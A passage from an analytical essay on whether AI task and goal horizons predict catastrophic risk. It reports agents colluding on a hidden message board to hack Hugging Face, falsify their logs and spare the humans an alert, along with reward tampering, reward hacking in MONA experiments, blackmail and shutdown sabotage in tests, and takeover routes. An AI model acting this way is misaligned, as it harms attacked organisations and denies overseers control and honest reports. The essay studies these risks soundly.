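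Their formulas also cover steps that can't be made small. Suppose each call has to make 1,000 moves in a row at 99% reliability per move, and the scaffold compares whole sequences. Two instances will rarely produce the same sequence, so the system needs many more attempts, and the million-move puzzle would cost more than 10,000 times as much as with one move per call.

### Why a model and its system can have different horizons

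By METR's standard, the puzzle looks more like a one-second task done a million times than a twelve-day task, even though a person making one move a second without rest would need about twelve days to finish it. METR counts the thousand maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. It applies the same rule to a search for a few facts in ten million words of text, because many people could each read a part. The puzzle can be divided in a similar way. Anyone who knows the strategy can calculate the position after any number of moves without making them, so a million people could each start from a different position and make one move.

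Debugging, METR's example of a long task, is different. A thousand instances working separately would do more debugging in total but couldn't complete a longer job. To do that, they would have to pass on what they had learned.

A scaffold that passes this on well can give a system a longer task horizon than the model has alone. Suppose a model has a 50% task horizon of one hour, and a day's work consists of eight one-hour pieces, each of which needs the results of the one before. With one attempt at each piece, the model finishes the day's work 0.4% of the time. If a reliable test can identify a correct piece, and the scaffold allows up to five independent attempts at each, the figure rises to 78%. With the scaffold, the model's 50% horizon would then be more than eight hours.

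That is probably too optimistic for real work. About a third of the tasks close to GPT-5's horizon seemed to be impossible for it. If each of the eight pieces has the same chance of being impossible for the model, even unlimited attempts will complete all eight only 4% of the time. To get past an impossible piece, the system needs a different model, a person, or another way of dividing up the work.

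METR's published horizons already include some of this effect, because METR always tests a model inside a scaffold that provides tools and manages the work. It first tries out the combination on a small set of tasks. Each horizon is therefore specific to one model in one scaffold, and a user with a better scaffold could get a longer horizon from the same model.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents formed a lasting process that nobody had designed. OpenAI was testing them on cybersecurity tasks that they were supposed to do separately, but many started to communicate, and together they broke into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two staff members from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research to investigate, and their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents'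 behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

About 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents' main motive seems to have been to get a passing score. By mistake, the test contained many tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. The agents soon worked out the answers by other means, but they believed that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. They hoped to find out at Hugging Face how the scorer worked. METR had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, and judged this to be the main motive for about 60. For about 30, it judged the main motive to be finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The investigators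 had no time to check these labels closely. OpenAI had not set up a scorer that read the records, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

The message board served as the group's memory. One agent that was running low on its compute allowance gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger allowance. The newcomer then coordinated hundreds of other agents, and while it was active it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Technical resets sometimes returned an agent to an earlier state, but its messages stayed on the board. One agent found messages from itself that it could not remember sending. After the period METR studied, a later set of agents found the board and adopted some of the first group's methods.

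Together, the agents did things that METR thinks a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done, even if it ran for a very long time. The clearest example involves the scorer, which ran only after an agent had submitted its work and stopped. This meant no agent could observe its own scoring, but some arranged for information about it to reach the other agents afterwards. Several risked failing their own task to do this.

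None of this shows that the individual agents had short horizons. Many ran for several days, and the record of a single agent's work was often many millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal OpenAI model. According to OpenAI's report, quoted by CyberScoop, the company had trained that model to be "highly persistent and diligent in its work" and to collaborate with other agents. Some of the agents planned projects that took days. The agents' goals were shorter-term, since most of their work was aimed at passing a test, but many also did work that could help only other agents.

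The case is therefore good evidence that a group can do more than any of its members, but not that members with short horizons would be enough. Activity fell sharply on 12 July when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven of the attack's most important coordinators. So many agents stopped that we can't tell how much the coordinators mattered, but agents that each lasted five minutes might have found it much harder to keep such a project going.

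### Does measuring the whole system solve the problem?

A defender of judging risk by horizon can accept all this and reply that assessors should measure the whole system, not its parts. A shipyard can take three years to build a ship even though no shift lasts more than eight hours. The puzzle system and the group that attacked Hugging Face both ran for far longer than one step, so an assessor who measured either as a whole would have found a long horizon in at least one sense.

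This is a strong reply to the claim that catastrophe does not require a long horizon. If a chain of short runs caused a catastrophe, the chain as a whole would have a long run length and probably a long task horizon. The other routes, such as a single action or a single answer, are better evidence for the claim because they do not need a chain.

The reply is a weaker defence of the rules people have actually proposed. If Osogami's limit on consecutive actions were 100, a relay of 10,000 agents could take a million actions in a row while each agent obeyed the limit. A regulator could close this gap by counting actions across the whole relay, but would first have to know that the relay existed. Cohen and colleagues' definition of a long-term planning agent refers to an algorithm designed to produce plans, which could cover a scaffold built for that purpose but fits an improvised message board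 poorly.

Timing also makes testing difficult, because a developer usually tests a model before release and its customers build their scaffolds afterwards. In the July incident, there was no group of agents to test when the evaluation started, but more than 50 agents were using the main message board within a few hours of its first message. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week after it happened. METR's existing tasks are also too short to measure a system that works for weeks, since METR already considers results above 16 hours unreliable.

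Measuring the whole system works well for a scaffold that a company builds and can hand over for testing. If the system forms by itself, or a customer assembles it later, an assessor can at best estimate how far the parts could be combined.

Meyerson and colleagues think that systems made of small steps could be safer, because a developer can limit what each call sees and affects, and can audit the calls separately. These controls help when a single step is dangerous, but much less when harmless steps add up to something dangerous. Someone who audited one call in the puzzle would see a disk move to another peg and learn very little about the purpose of the other million moves.

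### What an assessor would need to see

An assessor should first look for shared memory, meaning anything that one instance can write and a later one can read. This includes files, databases and message boards, as well as whatever the designers call memory. The assessor could run the system with its memory intact, run it again with the memory wiped after every call, and compare the longest tasks it completes. A large difference would mean that the model's own horizon is a poor guide to how long a task the system can complete.

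An assessor also needs to know every channel through which instances can affect one another, including unintended ones. METR's experience shows how misleading partial records can be. Its team first searched the records of about 285 agents for those that had written 15 messages about the attack. They found only three, though a more detailed search by OpenAI later found six. With about 1,300 records, the team could trace nearly all of a new sample of 100 messages. They discovered only then that some agents had made their records show a different command from the one they had run.

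Reading each agent's record separately might not be enough in future. One commenter on the LessWrong version of the investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, worried that agents could divide incriminating behaviour among themselves so that no single record would reveal it. Another replied that in this case almost any record would have alarmed a knowledgeable reader, and the first commenter largely agreed. OpenAI says in its technical report that the system-level safeguards it uses for its products would have recognised the incident as unsafe, and it plans more oversight of this kind for its research.

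An assessor also cannot count on the agents to report one another. Across all the records, METR found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did.

Finally, the assessor needs to know the total amount of work done by all the instances. If 700 agents each work for one day, their combined running time is nearly two years. A limit on the total would restrict a group however it divided its work, provided that someone could tell which instances belonged to it.

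Reviewing that much work is hard. Over six days at OpenAI, METR's team used about $400,000 of computing credits, mostly to have AI agents read records that were too long for people to review. The agents made errors that the team sometimes took a while to notice. They ran mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

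## Dangerous behaviour without lasting goals

A system could do serious harm even if its goal ended with the current action or episode, it had no goal of its own, or its failures were too inconsistent for a single goal to explain. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face seem to have been trying to get a passing score on a test, a goal that would have ended with the test. People who worry about AI takeover usually imagine systems with much longer-lasting goals, such as holding on to power for decades.

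Systems with no goal are the simplest case. The Soviet satellite system that mistook sunlight for missiles had no goal, and neither did the drug-discovery model that proposed nerve agents. Language models may also lack goals early in training. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) argues that before reinforcement learning they are not optimisers, meaning that they produce text without steering towards an outcome. The danger from a system without goals depends on what people ask it to do and what they connect it to. An assessor can't use goal horizon to judge that danger, because the system has no goal.

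### A button that costs more later

*Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay about agents that ignore the future, describes an agent with a single button. Pressing the button gives the agent a reward of +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. If the agent doesn't press it, it gets no reward in either episode.

Whether it presses depends on how much it cares about later rewards. In reinforcement learning, the usual way to add up rewards over time is the discounted return:

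$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here *r*₀ is the reward now, *r*₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor *γ* lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the agent values later rewards. If each episode counts as one step, the button gives these returns:

| | *γ* = 0 | *γ* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Press | 1 | 1 − 9 = −8 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 |

The agent presses when *γ* is 0 and refrains when *γ* is 0.9. The threshold is 0.1, where 1 − 10*γ* is zero. Over 100 episodes, an agent with *γ* = 0 would gain 100 points and lose 990. It would still press every time, because each loss comes from an earlier choice it can no longer change.

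Suppose the −10 stands for a poisoned river. Then the agent is dangerous because it ignores the future, and one with a longer horizon would be safer, but only if its later reward reflected the damage. Otherwise, it would poison the river too.

*Open Problems with Myopia* uses the button to make the opposite point. There, the designers want the agent to press it, because refraining resembles deception. A deceptive agent gives up some reward now, by hiding what it wants, to get more later. An agent that always takes the +1 would have no use for that strategy. So the same short-sightedness can make an agent less likely to deceive people but more likely to act in ways that harm them later.

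Setting *γ* to 0 doesn't guarantee that the agent presses, either. If successive agents are nearly identical, each can expect its predecessor to have made the same choice. If they all press, each one after the first gets 1 − 10 = −9, compared with 0 if they all refrain. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence of its predecessor's would therefore refrain, even though it cares only about its own episode.

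Uncertainty can have a similar effect. In another version of the example, every agent after step 1,000 receives the −10, and the agent doesn't know which step it is on. If it assigns probability *p* to being past step 1,000, the expected value of pressing is 1 − 10*p*, so it refrains when *p* is above 10%.

Trade can also make a short-term goal look like a long-term one. *Non-myopia stories* gives the example of an AI that wants stamps today. A seller offers it stamps now if it can ensure payment tomorrow, so it arranges the payment. Its planning horizon is at least a day, though it wants nothing after today, and an observer could easily conclude that it had a longer-lasting goal.

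### How a short-lived goal could motivate seizing control

Michael Cohen, who proposed the ban on long-term planning agents, had earlier studied why an agent might seize control of its reward. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an advanced agent may come to see its task as getting the reward sent, whatever the reward was meant to represent.

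In Hear This Idea's interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent's past experience fits equally well with its reward being the number on the box or the number the camera sees. It can test which is right by putting paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the paper, so the agent will learn to control what the camera sees. If people might take the paper away, the agent has a reason to stop them. In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Marcus Hutter write that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

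This argument doesn't prove that short-lived goals lead to takeover. Cohen's agent takes over the world because it wants to protect its reward for a very long time, and would go to great lengths to cut the risk of losing it from one in a million to one in ten million. He says in the interview that "a sufficiently myopic agent shouldn't behave this way". Experiments also use up a larger share of a myopic agent's remaining reward. A test that uses up one reward takes a fifth of the total if the agent has five left, but only a millionth if it has a million left. The 2022 paper discusses myopia as one possible way to avoid the problem, but raises concerns about it.

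A myopic agent might still hold up the piece of paper if that were quick and easy, and *Open Problems with Myopia* warns that such agents have an incentive to tamper with their reward or even with the person who gives it. The crucial question is how long it would take to get control. In the toy calculation at the start, an agent earned half a point per step for honest work and a full point per step once it controlled the points. If seizing control takes *s* steps and the episode has *T* steps left, seizing it pays when *T* is more than 2*s*. With 150 steps left, the agent's options are:

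| Steps needed to seize control | Points from honest work | Points from seizing control |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75 | 50 |
| 70 | 75 | 80 |
| 10 | 75 | 140 |

The agent has the same goal in every row. As people give it more access, or as it becomes more capable, *s* falls, and an agent that has worked honestly for years may suddenly have a reason to stop doing so. It would not have spent those years preparing. The risk of failure can still deter it. If a failed attempt earns nothing, an agent that needs ten steps has reason to try only if its chance of success is above 54%.

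A hypothetical company trains a system to write business plans. The system develops the goal of getting a low value in the memory location that held its error score during training, but only until the current episode ends. It can't change the value directly, so it writes good plans. It has no reason to add a step that would give it access next month, because its goal doesn't extend to next month's score. Later the company puts it in charge of the computers for ordinary business reasons, and it can now take them over and change the value itself.

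The system that wrote the earlier plan would have gained nothing from this opportunity, which answers the objection that a system clever enough to use it would have foreseen it and planned for it. A better objection is that changing a number in memory is not a catastrophe. For it to cause one, the episode would have to last long enough for people to interfere, and the system would have to be able to do great harm in stopping them.

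It can be unclear how long an episode lasts. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), Alex Mallen explains that an episode, the set of actions sharing one reward, might be only part of a conversation, if the system gets a separate reward for checking its own work, or might include work from many conversations. A system that treated its whole deployment as one episode could have a goal that lasted for months. Mallen considers takeover much more plausible in that case, but such a system would no longer have a short goal horizon.

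### Mallen's four routes to disaster

Mallen uses the term "fitness-seekers" for AIs that want to do well in whatever process selects their behaviour, for example by getting a high reward on the current episode. His later Redwood Research essay, *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), describes four ways they could lead to humans losing control. He calls the analysis speculative.

The most immediate danger is work that only looks good, which Mallen calls Potemkin work. A system that aims for a high score has no reason to put effort into anything nobody will check. If a developer asks it whether the next model is safe, it might write a thorough-looking report that misses the main problem, and the developer might release the model because of that report. Mallen thinks this would hold back safety research more than capabilities research, because gains in capability are easier to check. Poor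 work can have other causes, however, such as a lack of useful feedback in training. He also accepts that sloppy AI work might do some good if it slowed AI development and people used the extra time well.

Unstable motives are a different problem because one instance might pick up an ambitious long-term goal while it works, perhaps by chance or because someone gave it an enormous task. It could then pass the goal to others through shared notes or memory. A long-term goal would spread more easily than a desire for a high score today, because it gives the instance a reason to recruit others. As an example of a trait that spread between instances, Mallen cites the period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X.

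A person or another AI trying to take power could manipulate a fitness-seeker into acting against its developer, without changing its motivations, by promising it a high reward for helping. The reward could come after the episode ended, because whoever then controlled the training process could go back and reward what the system had done.

Finally, a very capable system might take control because that had become a more reliable way to get its reward than depending on people (the bottom row of the table above). Mallen is somewhat sceptical that reward on one episode would directly motivate an AI to take over the entire world, and he has doubts about whether AIs capable of doing so would still be fitness-seekers.

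Potemkin work and enforcement could both cause a disaster without anyone having a long-term goal, except perhaps the people relying on the work. With unstable motives and manipulation, either the AI or whoever manipulates it has a long-term goal by the time disaster happens, so these two routes are weak evidence that catastrophe needs no lasting goal. They are better evidence that a developer who finds only short-lived goals before release can't count on finding the same goals six months later.

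### Reasons for reassurance

Mallen also thinks that fitness-seekers are safer in important ways than an AI that hides a single long-term aim, partly because a takeover requires many steps. A system that gets its reward as soon as it has built one training exercise will probably run out of time before it can do anything irreversible to humanity.

A system might have an even narrower goal that covers only the return from its current action, the *G* in the formula above, and not the returns from its other actions in the episode. When a single reward arrives at the end and training does not discount it, every action has the same return, so this system would be just as useful as one whose goal covered the whole episode. Mallen thinks taking over with one action would be nearly impossible for it.

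This argument is quite convincing about takeover by today's systems, but less so about other catastrophes, because a system connected to a tank of toxic gas can release it with one action.

Separate episodes also have little reason to help one another. Suppose a takeover would need 1,000 of them, each seeking its own reward and willing to report another for a slightly higher score. The last one, which ends up in control of the rewards, has no obvious reason to reward the other 999. Philosophers know this problem as Parfit's hitchhiker. A traveller stranded in the desert promises to pay a driver for a lift once they reach town. A purely selfish traveller would have no reason to pay after arriving, so a driver who can predict this will refuse. In the same way, episodes that don't expect to be rewarded by the last one will not join the takeover, and those that do may still leave the risky work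 to others.

Mallen doesn't take much comfort from this, because the winner would give up almost nothing by repaying, so even a slight tendency to keep promises might be enough. The July attack partly supports his caution, since several of OpenAI's agents risked failing their own task to get information to the others. But OpenAI had trained its model to collaborate, so their behaviour wasn't a pure test of selfishness.

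Probably the most useful reason for reassurance is that short-horizon AIs should misbehave early. An AI with a plan for the next decade can behave well until it is strong enough to win, but one whose goals cover only the current episode has no better opportunity to wait for and little reason to mind being caught next week. It will tend to cheat while it is still weak and clumsy, which warns its developers. Mallen already sees signs of this in systems that write the expected answers directly into their programs or play down problems with their work.

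A warning helps only if developers respond well. If they train the system not to do each thing they catch it doing, it may learn to cheat only where nobody looks. The training might also produce a system that hides its misbehaviour in order to stay in use, which would give it a longer goal horizon than it started with. Or developers may recognise the problem but carry on because a competitor is close behind. Early warnings are still useful because they give developers a chance to slow down, which they might not get with a patient AI that hides a long-term goal.

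### Does short-sighted training prevent cheating?

If short-lived goals are safer, developers could try to produce them by changing what training rewards. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, tests one way to do this. The method is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward in a way its designers would not want, especially when the hack takes more than one step.

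Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for rewards that come later in the episode. A system can therefore learn to take a first step whose only benefit is that it makes cheating possible afterwards. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes that credit. It trains each action on

$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^I + r^A$$

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer has to judge before seeing what the action leads to. The system can still learn to do things that pay off later, but only if they make sense to the overseer at the time.

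In the first of three environments, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program, which the researchers scored partly on those tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, followed by poor programs that passed them. These programs scored high but did badly on a better set of hidden tests. With MONA, the model's measured score was lower but its programs were better.

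In the second environment, the model had to rewrite each loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten version. The researchers had made up the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model conveyed nationality through the tone of its rewrites. It described a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it wrote that she had very little disposable income. A second model that checked for mentions of nationality rarely flagged any. The MONA-trained model did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

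The third was a simple grid game in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera pointed at the hole ended the game when it detected a box going in. The agent got 1 point per box and lost 0.01 per move, so it could score higher by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in, as long as this took fewer than 100 extra moves. An agent trained to look one step ahead didn't learn to block the camera. The further ahead agents were trained to look, the more likely they were to learn it.

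These results are good evidence that horizon matters, because the system got the same supervision under both methods and only the training horizon changed. They also give the short-horizon objection some support, because the language model learned to deceive the people scoring it even though each episode had just two steps. A rule about agents that plan months ahead would not have covered either system.

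MONA does not prevent cheating that takes one step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The model could also gain by misleading the overseer about an action's benefits. MONA worked only when the overseer did not know the results. When the researchers based approval on how a fixed copy of the model finished the task, the model again hid nationality in its summaries.

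The main drawback of MONA is that a system trained with it can't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognise. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think a system trained with MONA would have had great difficulty finding that move. They don't recommend MONA for today's systems and think better monitoring is a more sensible first step.

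Myopic training also might not produce a myopic agent, as *Open Problems with Myopia* points out. If an overseer rewards each action that looks good for a company's long-term profit, the highest-scoring system might be one that cares about long-term profit. The MONA experiments measured behaviour, so they can't establish what goals the models had.

### Harmful conduct in short tests

The experiments that got the most attention in 2025 tested what models do when someone threatens to replace them or switch them off. For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. In one version of this scenario, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour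 in AI systems, gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, that number fell to 7.

Both tests show that a model can do something seriously wrong within one brief task, so a short run length is not much protection. They are weaker evidence of how long the models' goals lasted. In the blackmail test, Anthropic's instructions gave the model a broad goal that conflicted with the plans of the company in the scenario. In the maths test, o3's goal may have been only to finish the problems, which would make it a good example of a goal that ended with the task.

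Contrived tests like these can show that a behaviour is possible and what makes it more likely, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens in ordinary use, because researchers designed the scenarios to make bad options attractive and to leave few good ones. The models may also suspect that they are being tested. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real, but in less than 7% of those where it said it was being evaluated. This difference doesn't prove that the model's belief about the situation caused the blackmail.

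The attack on Hugging Face is harder to dismiss as the product of a scripted scenario, because nobody had written a story to tempt the agents into breaking into a real company. It is the clearest case so far of serious misconduct in pursuit of a short-lived goal, although the task was not brief.

A single dramatic run doesn't show that a model has a stable goal, either. When Hägele and colleagues repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, it responded differently nearly every time.

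### Failures that follow no consistent goal

Hägele and colleagues wanted to know how much of AI systems' error comes from consistently doing the wrong thing, and how much from doing different things on different attempts. Suppose the right dose of a medicine is 10 milligrams. One model always recommends 14. Another recommends 6 half the time and 14 the other half. Each is wrong by 4 every time, so each has an average squared error of 16, which one can split into two parts:

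$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much its answers spread around their average. The first model's error is all bias, while the second's is all variance because its answers average exactly 10. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. Only the first model looks as if it were pursuing a wrong goal, but either could harm a patient.

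They applied this idea to Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each question. The tasks included programming problems and questions about science and AI safety. The longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This was partly because harder questions take longer. But when the researchers split the answers to each question into a longer and a shorter half, the longer answers were still less consistent, though about as accurate.

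Increasing model size did not reliably fix this. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

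If they are right, that supports the objection, since an industrial accident doesn't require a lasting goal. It also gives assessors a reason to keep measuring run length, because this kind of inconsistency grows as systems work for longer. However, the measure is the share of error due to variance, and a rise in that share doesn't necessarily mean more accidents. If a model's error falls from 40 to 12 while the part due to variance falls from 10 to 6, its error-incoherence doubles from 25% to 50%, even though both quantities have fallen.

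The tasks also had clear right answers, and the researchers did not think training had meaningfully rewarded the wrong thing. They warn that where training does reward the wrong thing, consistent errors could come to dominate as models improve. Mallen worries about such cases, in which systems learn to satisfy whoever checks their work. He describes current misbehaviour as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like fitness-seeking. He and the researchers could both be right, about different tasks.

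Averaging independent answers divides the variance by the number of answers, so a hospital could ask the inconsistent model for the dose 32 times and get an average close to 10 milligrams. It would have to do this before treating the patient, because it can't give 32 different doses and average the results. Averaging wouldn't prevent the consistent model's error, because that model would give the same wrong dose every time.

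## What a measured horizon predicts and what it misses

Catastrophe may not require a long horizon, but horizon could still help people find dangerous systems. A *risk indicator* is a measurable property that helps predict danger, whether or not it causes the danger. Most of the evidence on horizon as a risk indicator concerns task horizon, because METR has published many measurements of it.

### What a good indicator has to do

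Suppose a regulator has 200 models, ten of them dangerous, and can't examine them all closely, so it examines only those with a task horizon above eight hours. If nine of the dangerous models and 19 of the safe ones are above that line, the regulator examines 28 models and misses one dangerous one. Picking 28 at random would probably find only one or two of the ten, so horizon would be a useful indicator here, though how useful depends on what the missed model can do. Lowering the line might catch the tenth model, but the regulator would have to examine many more safe ones.

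The warning also has to come in time, and underestimating the horizon delays it. Suppose models become dangerous at a horizon of 40 hours, horizons double every four months, and the regulator needs eight months to prepare. It should start preparing when the horizon reaches ten hours, two doublings earlier. But if the measured horizon is only half the true one, the true horizon is already 20 hours when the measurement reaches ten, and the regulator has four months left instead of eight.

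### Why horizon might track other dangerous abilities

The best defence of using task horizon to judge risk is that models that can do longer tasks tend to be better at nearly everything, which may include dangerous things that take only a single response. If so, a regulator could track horizon as a sign of risk even if long tasks aren't themselves dangerous.

There is decent evidence that horizon measures something broader than endurance. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on METR's 228 software tasks. They estimated one ability score for each AI, based on which tasks it solved and how difficult those were. After rescaling, these scores almost exactly matched the logarithms of METR's horizons (R² = 0.996, where 1 is an exact match). METR's horizon is therefore close to an overall score on these tasks, expressed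 in hours. Both numbers come from the same tasks, though, so the match doesn't show that horizon tracks ability at anything else.

One can compare task horizon with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The ECI has risen roughly linearly over time while task horizon has grown exponentially, so each additional ECI point has tended to come with about the same percentage increase in horizon. Forecasters use this relationship to estimate horizons for models that METR hasn't tested.

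But nearly every measure of AI capability has risen for years, and any two quantities that rise over the same period will correlate. Suppose two scores share an upward trend with a variance of 9, and each also has independent variation with a variance of 1. Across all the years, the correlation between them is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. Among models released in the same month, the trend contributes nothing and the correlation is zero, so a regulator comparing those models couldn't use one score to predict the other. The defence needs evidence that among models released at the same time, the ones with longer horizons are usually more dangerous, and a chart of the last six years can't provide it.

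Different abilities also reach dangerous levels at different times. METR found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work but very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. In early 2025, when every model's software horizon was still under three hours, OpenAI's o3 already outperformed most virologists on questions in their own specialties. A regulator who examined models only once they reached an eight-hour horizon would have discovered that knowledge about ten months late, however much or little it would help an attacker.

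The defence applies only to general-purpose models, too. The drug-discovery model that proposed nerve agents couldn't have attempted a single one of METR's tasks.

### Did horizon anticipate the jump in hacking?

Hacking ability should be among the easier things to predict from a measured horizon, because a serious attack usually takes many steps, each dependent on the last, and METR's tasks include cybersecurity. *How to game the METR plot*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong by the user shash42, points out that most of the tasks in the range of task lengths that then determined the leading models' horizons were hacking challenges or machine-learning engineering. That range contained only 14 tasks, so success at one or two more could raise a model's horizon considerably.

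If a company trained its model on hacking, the model's measured horizon would probably lengthen even if it improved at nothing else. That makes horizon a better indicator of hacking skill but a worse one of other skills. Even a strong correlation between horizon and hacking skill would be little evidence of a model's skill in biology.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has estimated task horizons for cybersecurity separately. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated these horizons were doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth per year. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber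 capabilities* calls Claude Mythos Preview a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and compares each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five.

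The index and AISI's horizons are different measures, so converting seven months into a difference in horizon gives only a rough estimate. If a cyber horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a model seven months ahead has a horizon about 2.8 times as long as expected. The ends of the interval, three and 13 months, correspond to horizons about 1.6 and 6.8 times as long.

The jump was clearest in developing exploits, which means turning a known weakness into a way to break in. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, call it a step-change over earlier models and say it was one of Anthropic's main reasons for not releasing Mythos Preview generally. Anthropic instead gave the model to selected organisations to use in securing their software.

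It is harder to judge whether the model was also much better at finding weaknesses. Across 21 notable organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Epoch AI points out that Anthropic had provided up to $100 million of credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and reported four that weren't real.

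Someone watching METR's horizons would have had a hint that this was coming. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12. If horizons were doubling every four months, the second figure should have been under eight. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, and by early March she thought her forecasts were much too conservative. But *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) also notes that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Eight hours is well inside that interval, so the hint could have been noise.

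METR's measurement of Mythos Preview came too late to be a public warning. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, and METR published its horizon on 8 May, with a notice that results above 16 hours were unreliable. METR may well have known the result sooner, since it often finishes a measurement well before publishing it. METR also labels the version it tested as an early one. Epoch AI found that an early version was close to GPT-5.5 at hacking, and that the version Anthropic's partners received in April was much stronger. METR listed GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a published horizon.

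Anyone who extended AISI's horizon trend in February would have expected much better AI hackers within a year or so. That forecast would have been valuable and right about the direction, but they would still have been surprised by how soon the improvement came, in April. Anthropic based its decision to restrict the model partly on tests of whether it could write working exploits, and a horizon estimate probably couldn't have replaced those tests.

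### How wide the error bars are

METR estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a METR essay on the measure's limits, Thomas Kwa, one of the original study's main authors, says he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5. Error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, according to METR, and they have widened as models approach the test's upper limit.

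This is a serious problem for the regulator whose threshold is eight hours, because Opus 4.5 could be above or below it. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, since models tend to do well or badly on the same tasks. Even so, Kwa thinks it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% better than the previous best.

Horizon estimates for the best models are uncertain mainly because there are too few long tasks. To find the length at which a model fails half the time, researchers need many tasks that it fails. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. This narrowed the intervals, but the new tasks were soon too easy for better models as well. Analysis choices also matter more when the estimate depends on so few tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon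 results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones.

The human times are also uncertain. METR's averages leave out people who tried a task and failed. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for these failures raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The analysis did not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people.

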